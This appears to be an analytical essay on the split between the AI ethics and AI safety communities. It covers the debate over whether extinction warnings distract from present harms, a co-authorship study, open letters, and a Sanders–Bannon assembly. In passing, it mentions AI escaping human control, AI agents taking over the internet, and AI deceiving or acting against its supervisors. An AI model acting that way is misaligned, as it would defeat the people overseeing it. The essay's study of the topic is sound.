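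People often compromise on details but rarely on policy core beliefs. Sabatier therefore expected people who share those beliefs to form lasting coalitions, and people who only support the same bill to soon stop working together.

In 1987 Sabatier and two colleagues drew on disputes over land and water at Lake Tahoe to describe the "devil shift", the tendency of people in a long political conflict to overestimate how malicious and powerful their opponents are. This makes compromise look naive and gives allies a reason to stay together.

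The sociologists David Snow, Robert Benford and their colleagues studied how movements recruit people with other concerns. In what they called frame bridging, a movement contacts people who already hold compatible views. In frame extension, it takes up a concern outside its original purpose because potential supporters care about it. An AI safety group would be bridging if it told parents worried about chatbots that it also wants companies to test products before release. It would be extending its frame if it campaigned for higher wages to attract trade unions.

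### AI ethics and AI safety

AI ethics researchers mostly study harms that AI is already causing, such as discrimination, misinformation and loss of privacy. AI safety researchers concentrate on systems that might escape human control. In *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety* (2024), the mathematician Olle Häggström recounts that Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist who began working on safety at OpenAI in 2022, had thought "AI ethics" and "AI safety" meant nearly the same thing until he learned that the two communities "despise each other". Häggström, who mostly sides with the safety camp, thinks Aaronson exaggerated only slightly.

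The main complaint from the ethics side is that talk of extinction distracts people from present harms and helps the companies that cause them. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, set out the reasoning as follows:

- Talk of existential risk increases hype and investment in AI.
- It lets technology executives dominate the policy debate while they argue for regulating themselves.
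- It lets companies steer public discussion towards the future.
- It leads politicians to write laws about future systems.
- If it has these effects, it distracts people from the harms AI causes today.

A June 2023 editorial in *Nature* argued that the idea of an all-powerful machine encourages countries to race to build one, according to an extract published by the AI Now Institute, which studies the social consequences of AI. It said this attracts investment and weakens the case for regulation.

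In *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, Kayser-Bril (2026) contrasts cigarette makers, who asked for more evidence of harm, with AI companies, which point to a much bigger harm that has not happened yet. His best evidence is the timing of events at the European Commission. A 2021 Commission document on AI did not list the collapse of society among the risks. In September 2023 the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, repeated the warning about extinction and then praised voluntary rules that companies had designed. A few months later she pushed to weaken much of the EU's AI Act.

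This shows that politicians took up the language of extinction, but not that the language weakened the law. Companies were also lobbying against the AI Act directly, and governments feared falling behind in AI. Nicolas Kayser-Bril himself doubts that executives planned the strategy in secret meetings, and thinks it more likely that they noticed the story was working and kept telling it.

Swoboda and colleagues found no evidence that alarm about extinction had attracted investment in AI. Funding for generative AI rose almost eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but ChatGPT could have caused both the investment and the alarm. They also noted that many of the people who publicly warned of extinction were academics or worked for charities, and so had no company to promote. One of the paper's seven authors works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on existential risk.

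In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026), Scott Alexander, whose 2015 list of worried researchers was an early reply to sceptics, disputes the accusation that warnings about AI risk are made in bad faith. He cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, most of them academics, in which more than half gave at least a 10% chance to human extinction or similar disempowerment. He adds that the heads of AI companies gave the same warnings before they had companies that could profit from them.

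Alexander's evidence makes it hard to believe that the warnings are simply a sales tactic, but it doesn't rule out a milder version of the complaint. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2023), in *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural*, suggest that academics who sincerely warn about extinction may unintentionally help AI companies by making the companies' products sound powerful and important. This could happen even if the warnings are correct.

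### Each side accuses the other of helping industry

By autumn 2026 people with opposite politics were making the same accusation. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who has advised President Trump on AI, called Anthropic's warnings a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", meaning that the company wanted rules that would shut out competitors. *The Real AI Threat Is Already Here*, an article in The Nation, quotes him while criticising the same warnings from the left. It argues that speculation about uncontrollable AI helps people avoid thinking about AI that obeys its owners, such as the system the Israeli army used to draw up lists of people to kill in Gaza. Sacks and many in AI ethics share a low opinion of the safety movement, but this has not made them allies, since he wants less regulation and most people in AI ethics want more.

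Meanwhile, people worried about AI risk were accusing industry of organising the attacks on them. In *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, Johnston (2026) argues that industry insiders and political groups promoted much of the online criticism that followed Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic. Each side could therefore believe that the other was serving the industry's interests.

This looks like a devil shift, but both accusations may be partly true, because companies disagree with one another and can profit from different messages. To show that either camp overestimates the other's malice, researchers would have to compare its beliefs with an independent measure of the other's motives and influence, which nobody has done for AI.

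Häggström found that demands for the other side to stop talking came overwhelmingly from AI ethics rather than AI safety. He had expected the two communities to complain about each other equally. The safety researchers he knew had little objection to ethics research and were mainly annoyed at being told that their own work was harmful.

That imbalance may reflect which side had more power. *From Algorithmic Monoculture to Epistemic Monoculture?* (Ahmed, 2023) describes how AI safety quickly grew from a hobby of a few small communities into a well-funded field with worldwide influence. A group that already has governments' attention has little need to ask its rivals to be quiet. Bristow and colleagues also report that ethics researchers had heard their concerns dismissed as "pet issues" and that some had suffered professionally for raising them. The safety side disputes that it has more resources.

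Some of the hostility comes from misunderstanding what the other camp believes. Many safety researchers worry about AI because they expect the critical period to come within years, which is why Häggström wants to drop the label "long-term". Yet Shazeda Ahmed wrote that the British government's 2023 AI Safety Summit was concerned with a future hundreds of years away.

### Does talk of extinction reduce concern about present harms?

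Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the distraction claim on the public in three online experiments between February and June 2024, with 10,800 participants in all. The first experiment had 3,000 Americans, the second had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 people in Britain, and the third had 4,800 Americans.

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi divided participants at random into groups. One group read five news headlines and opening paragraphs about AI as a catastrophic danger. Others read about immediate harms or about benefits, and a control group read nothing. They had used ChatGPT to rewrite real news items in a uniform style, so that differences in the writing would not affect the results.

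Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing each kind of harm, how likely the harm was within ten years, and how big its impact would be. Those who had read about catastrophe thought AI more capable of causing one, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. They did not become consistently less worried about immediate harms, and in the first experiment they thought AI more capable of causing those too, by 0.18 points. Participants thought immediate harms more likely than existential ones, whatever they had read.

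One result gives the distraction claim some support. In the second experiment, people who had read about catastrophe rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. This just missed statistical significance after a correction for the large number of comparisons. In the third experiment the difference was 0.11 points in the other direction. A simple average of the two is:

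(−0.42 + 0.11) / 2 ≈ −0.16

That is less than 2% of the scale's range. Headlines about extinction may make present harms seem slightly less important, but the experiments rule out a large effect of the kind critics describe, at least in the minutes after reading.

Participants rated each concern separately, so they could worry more about extinction without worrying less about anything else. Newspaper editors and committees have limited space and time, so giving one issue more attention can leave less for others. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the risks of treating AI as human, accepts the experimental result but notes that it doesn't show whether talk of extinction affects funding, the choice of experts or regulators' attention.

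The effect on funding could go either way, as Häggström explains. If the total amount available for studying the effects of AI is fixed, whatever safety gains, ethics loses. But alarm about AI could also increase the total. Suppose funders spend £10 million a year on each field, and warnings of extinction then raise safety's share from 50% to 70%. Ethics would be no worse off as long as its 30% of the new total came to at least £10 million:

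total ≥ £10 million / 0.30 ≈ £33 million

So ethics researchers would lose money unless total funding rose by about two-thirds. Häggström cites an early look at the data by Grunewald (2023), who found that attention and resources for AI ethics grew substantially in the months after the two open letters of spring 2023. This counts against the idea that AI safety had been taking attention and resources away from AI ethics. The letters may not have caused the growth, because ChatGPT and GPT-4 were drawing attention to every aspect of AI at the time.

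The experiments also could not address mistrust. If an ethics researcher believes that safety advocates are working for the companies, evidence that the public can worry about two things at once gives her no reason to change her mind.

### Two groups that seldom write together

Thorin Bristow and colleagues think that part of the problem is sorting, in which people's opinions on many separate questions line up so that everyone seems to belong to one of two camps. Conflict researchers regard this as dangerous because it leaves few people who can explain each camp to the other and makes stereotypes more believable. Bristow and his colleagues thought the subject so sensitive that they withheld some references to protect individuals.

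They found that safety researchers and ethics researchers agreed on a good deal, including that companies don't take responsibility seriously enough and that governments need strong rules. The two camps disagreed mainly about whether people will ever build AI that they cannot control. Their values also differed, as safety researchers tended to count everybody equally, including future generations, while ethics researchers gave priority to people who are already disadvantaged. In Sabatier's terms, the camps agree about many policies but have different policy core beliefs, so he would expect them to cooperate on particular bills and then stop.

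Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, used co-authorship to measure the separation between safety and ethics researchers. From 6,442 papers on safety or ethics at 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025, they analysed the 4,564 authors who had at least two papers in the set. They found that 83.1% of collaborations were between two safety authors or two ethics authors. If people had chosen their co-authors without regard to field, the figure would have been about 50%.

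Half of these authors, however, did not belong clearly to either side. Dani Roytburg and Beck Miller classified people by the key terms in their papers, and 2,328 of the 4,564 (51%) had used terms from both fields. The headline figure seems to have left these people out or assigned each of them to one side. Roytburg and Miller report that 73.5% of safety authors' collaborations and 68.2% of ethics authors' collaborations were within their own field. That is about 2.77 safety collaborations and 2.14 ethics collaborations for every one between the fields. These give the overall figure exactly if there were no other kinds of collaboration:

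(2.77 + 2.14) / (2.77 + 2.14 + 1) ≈ 0.83

The specialists are therefore clearly separate, but many established researchers use the vocabulary of both fields.

Roytburg and Miller also call the links between the fields fragile because they depend on a few well-connected people. The top 5% of authors lay on 88.1% of the shortest routes between safety and ethics researchers, but when Roytburg and Miller shuffled the field labels at random, the figure was still 86.4%. Most academic networks depend on a few prolific people, and this one would look much the same if the two fields were on good terms.

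Co-authorship patterns cannot show hostility, because specialists in different branches of medicine also write mainly with their own colleagues. The separation between the camps may have contributed to their quarrel by leaving people to learn about the other camp from social media, or the quarrel may have discouraged them from working together.

Bristow and colleagues recommend that people speak up when they agree with the other side. A safety researcher who criticises colleagues for dismissing discrimination should be more believable than an ethics researcher who says the same thing, much as Australians took criticism better from other Australians. Some ethics researchers say cooperation would be easier if safety researchers acknowledged that talk of extinction benefits technology companies, whether or not the danger is real. Safety researchers could do this without giving up any belief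 about AI.

### Three public statements

Public statements provide a record of who was willing to endorse which framing. Three have been especially prominent.

In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute asked AI laboratories in an open letter to "immediately pause for at least 6 months" the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, according to Daily Nous' *A Petition to Pause Training of AI Systems* (2023). It accused the laboratories of being in an out-of-control race and called on governments to impose a moratorium if the companies did not act quickly. More than 30,000 people eventually signed the letter, including Yoshua Bengio and Elon Musk.

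In May 2023, the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI "alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war". Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it.

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute organised a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, AI that outperforms the best human minds. The ban would last until scientists broadly agreed that superintelligence could be developed safely and the public strongly supported it. Semafor's *New petition calls for ban on AI “superintelligence”* (2025) lists Prince Harry, the rapper will.i.am and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Trump, among the signatories. Hinton and Bengio signed this one too.

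| | March 2023 | May 2023 | October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severity | Loss of control of civilisation | Human extinction | Loss of control, possibly extinction |
| Blame | Laboratories are racing recklessly | None | Little |
| Demand | Six-month pause in training the strongest systems | Make the risk a priority | Ban on superintelligence until it is safe and has public support |
| Notable signatories | Bengio, Musk | Hinton, Bengio, heads of leading AI companies | Hinton, Bengio, Bannon, Prince Harry |
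| Notable absentees | Hinton, heads of leading AI companies | Yann LeCun, leading ethics researchers | Heads of leading AI companies |

### What the pause letter's critics objected to

Some of the strongest criticism of the March letter came from researchers whose work it cited. One was Margaret Mitchell of Hugging Face, who co-wrote the well-known 2021 paper on the dangers of large language models often called "Stochastic Parrots". She later ignored her invitation to the Expert Survey. Mitchell complained that the letter's priorities suited the Future of Life Institute's supporters, and that ignoring present harms was "a privilege that some of us don't have", as quoted in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*. She also said it was unclear what "more powerful than GPT-4" meant.

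The paper's authors soon replied together through the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which one of them, Timnit Gebru, had founded. They agreed with some of the letter's recommendations, such as marking AI-generated images as such, but wrote that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed these proposals (DAIR, 2023). They wanted regulators to focus on transparency, accountability and the exploitation of workers.

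These critics wanted the letter to hold companies more responsible, and for different things. They also objected to describing AI as a mind with a will of its own. The writer Richard Seymour, quoted in The Nation, later made the same objection, arguing that such language hides the human purposes behind technology.

Advocates who want to reassure AI researchers can present the danger as a technical problem that is nobody's fault, which avoids accusing the people who build AI. But to ethics researchers, this framing looks like an excuse for the companies, so it may win over one group of researchers and lose the other.

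The letter's organisers and the way they collected signatures also caused trouble. Musk's foundation was a major donor to the Future of Life Institute, which made it easier to suspect a commercial motive. According to PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development*, several signatures were fake, including those of Yann LeCun and Xi Jinping, and the institute then began to verify new ones.

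### Did a severe message with a small demand attract more researchers?

The May statement was the most severe of the three and asked for the least. It was signed by the heads of three leading AI companies who had not signed the March letter, which suggests that severity is not what puts developers off. The obvious explanation is that the letter asked them to stop training their best systems and the statement did not. But the statement also did not accuse them of anything, and two documents are too few to separate the effect of blame from that of demand.

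Hinton's case is weaker evidence about framing than it looks, because he was still working for Google in March and had left by May. He might have refused to sign the first letter whatever it said.

LeCun's case suggests the opposite. He signed the mild 2015 letter on beneficial AI but not the 2023 statement, although neither blamed anyone and both asked for very little. The main difference was that the 2023 statement mentioned extinction, which LeCun did not consider a serious possibility. To get his signature, the organisers would probably have had to drop the claim that mattered most to them.

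The number of signatures doesn't show which message researchers preferred. The March letter had far more than the May statement, but it was open to the public, while the Center for AI Safety sought out experts and public figures for the statement. We would also need to know how many researchers saw each one and declined to sign. A cheap survey could measure this preference by showing each researcher either the letter or the statement at random and asking whether they would sign it.

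Signing the May statement also didn't require the critics of AI ethics or AI safety, or the companies, to change anything they were doing. AI Now Institute's director, Amba Kak, thought that letters from industry leaders were "essentially drawing boundaries around who counts as an expert in this conversation". This is boundary work again, but this time the people worried about extinction are inside the boundary and their critics are outside it.

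The 2025 statement clearly drew a wider range of signatories than either of the others, but it is less clear that it lost researchers. The company heads who signed in May 2023 did not sign it, but most of them lead businesses that are trying to build superintelligence, so they would have been endorsing a ban on their own plans. Hinton and Bengio, the best-known researchers who had become worried, signed both statements.

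Researchers outside those companies may have found the ban easier to accept than the six-month pause. It applied to systems that did not yet exist, so a professor could support it without changing their own research. Some researchers may have refused to sign alongside Bannon, but no one has reported how many refused.

### Sanders and Bannon

The alliance between left and right became much more visible in September 2026, when the Future of Life Institute held a "Pro-Human Assembly" in Washington, D.C. Bernie Sanders, a left-wing senator, and Bannon spoke one after the other to nearly 300 people. The institute had published 33 principles for its "pro-human" movement that March, including keeping humans in charge of AI and holding companies accountable for its effects. The event also attracted actors, religious leaders and parents whose children had died by suicide after talking to chatbots,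 according to NHPR's *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon to share a stage* (2026).

Sanders and Bannon agreed most clearly on who was to blame. Sanders said technology leaders were making decisions for profit and that the public had had almost no say. Bannon attacked the same people for their arrogance and said the public did not trust them. He also told the audience, "We're not doomers," as quoted in KPCW's *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon call for curbs on AI* (2026).

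Sanders talked about AI escaping human control, and he wanted an immediate pause, a permanent ban on superintelligence and a treaty with China. Bannon wanted slower development and a national regulator, but he also wanted to cut China off from American AI and remove all Chinese nationals from American laboratories.

Sanders and Bannon's disagreement over China matters because an international pause would need China's consent, which Sanders hoped to get by negotiating and which Bannon's policy would make harder to obtain. Under Sabatier's framework, they are unlikely to stay allies for long because they disagree about what causes the danger and whom the government should protect. They could still both support the same bill on testing or liability.

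Blaming executives brought the populists together but made other allies harder to keep. A few days before the assembly, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI had called for a slowdown. They were closer to Sanders on that question than most of Congress was, yet he and Bannon had built their speeches around attacking people like them. Bannon's proposal to expel Chinese nationals would also mean that many AI researchers lose colleagues and some lose their own jobs. An AI safety group that wants researchers' help would have to decide whether Bannon's support is worth being associated with that proposal.

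The same assembly suggests that a broad coalition need not drop the subject of existential risk. Sanders said he would introduce a bill the following week to ban superintelligence. But the House was instead due to vote on the Ratepayer Protection Act, which was meant to protect households from higher electricity bills caused by data centres. House Speaker Mike Johnson said that companies should be responsible for safety and that a moratorium would let China overtake the United States.

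### Should safety advocates take up jobs and fairness?

Supporters of a broader movement think that AI safety cannot win without people who care about other issues. Message tests support this view, since messages about jobs and children did best and those about extinction did worst. Transformer argued in spring 2026 that mainstream fears about jobs, cyberattacks and surveillance could bring existential risk onto the political agenda. It noted that Leading the Future, a group of political committees opposed to strict regulation, had reported raising more than $75 million. A small community of experts could not match that sum, but many voters might offset it.

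Alex McCoy leads work with the left at Humans First, a political advocacy group. He told Transformer that jobs and fairness are what people are feeling now, but that this "doesn't mean that they don't believe in Skynet", the hostile AI in the *Terminator* films. In his view, a campaign can start with people's jobs without having to persuade them to forget about extinction.

Many safety advocates have feared that existential risk would drop out of legislation if politicians responded to voters' anger about AI with help for displaced workers or lower electricity bills and then said the problem was solved. They have in mind laws like the Ratepayer Protection Act, which would not stop a company from training a system it could not control.

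Another objection is that the proposed link between the issues is false. One of Transformer's readers wrote that losing control of AI is not an extension of losing jobs to it, because the first involves an AI acting against the people meant to supervise it. Laws written for one problem may do nothing about the other. A tax on automation, for example, might slow companies slightly but would not require anyone to test models for deception.

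The objection is weaker for issues that lead to broad safeguards such as testing and legal liability. If a safety group worked with parents worried about chatbots to win these safeguards, that would be frame bridging. Wages and copyright are harder to connect to the control of advanced AI. A safety group that campaigns on them is extending its frame, and its new supporters may leave once they get what they want.

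Anton Leicht, who worried that protesters would discredit reasonable groups, also expects the broad approach to fail. Transformer quoted his prediction that a coalition would be "captured by reductive overtones" and muddy the debate with unworkable proposals. Cathy Rogers suggested that regular meetings might give AI groups the common goal they lack, but she wasn't sure. Striking Hollywood writers, residents fighting a data centre and researchers writing about superintelligence had shown little sign of working together.

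Safety advocates could lower the risk of dilution by deciding in advance which provisions they will not give up. A coalition that insists that every bill it supports require testing for loss of control can let its members use whatever arguments suit their audiences. This would work only if the safety advocates brought enough votes, money or expertise for the other members to want to keep them in the coalition.

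### Allies who don't believe in existential risk

Some potential allies reject warnings of extinction but agree that the world is badly prepared for disasters. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who write the newsletter AI as Normal Technology, think these warnings are mistaken and harm AI safety. But in autumn 2026 they wrote that the safety and effective altruism communities were right about how little governments invest in preventing catastrophes.

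Narayanan and Kapoor's main example is pandemics. A 2019 report for the World Health Organization and the World Bank warned of a virus that could kill 50 to 80 million people, and put the cost of adequate preparation at $1 to $2 per person per year in most countries. Governments did not pay for it, and they have ignored most of the improvements recommended by at least 11 high-level panels since 2009. Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that voters reward politicians for spending money on relief after a disaster but not for preventing one.

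They think cybersecurity is in an even worse state, because its specialists do not usually study the possibility of a general collapse. When Dario Amodei said that groups of AI agents might be able to take over the entire internet, they found the wording somewhat exaggerated but the danger worth studying. They also worry about slow damage, such as chatbots drawing readers away from news sites and so reducing journalists' income.

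They think AI makes existing dangers worse and that the remedy is to strengthen society's defences. For example, they object to treating AI-assisted bioweapons as an alignment problem. This is a real disagreement about causes, but it leaves more room for cooperation than the public argument over extinction suggests. People who expect AI to seek power and people who expect criminals to misuse it both have a reason to want hospitals, laboratories and computer networks that can withstand an attack.

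The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh makes a similar case for defining AI safety more broadly. She and a colleague reviewed 383 peer-reviewed papers on AI safety published up to November 2023. Very few dealt explicitly with extinction, and about two-thirds proposed or tested practical ways to reduce some risk. Kasirzadeh (2025), in *From Doomsday to Due Diligence*, argues that a broad definition would make coalitions easier to build, because specialists in software security, ethics and engineering would see that others valued their expertise. She adds that it would let legislators regulate failures they can observe without judging predictions about superintelligence.

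Kasirzadeh's review shows that much of the research already has little to do with extinction, so many researchers could join a broad coalition without changing their subject, though the review doesn't test whether they would. Like the proposal to describe AI as unreliable software, a broad definition also makes it easier to leave out the most severe danger, which she still wants considered.

Narayanan and Kapoor could therefore be allies for a bill on pandemic preparedness or cybersecurity, but they would have no reason to support a ban on superintelligence, because they don't believe in the danger it is meant to prevent.
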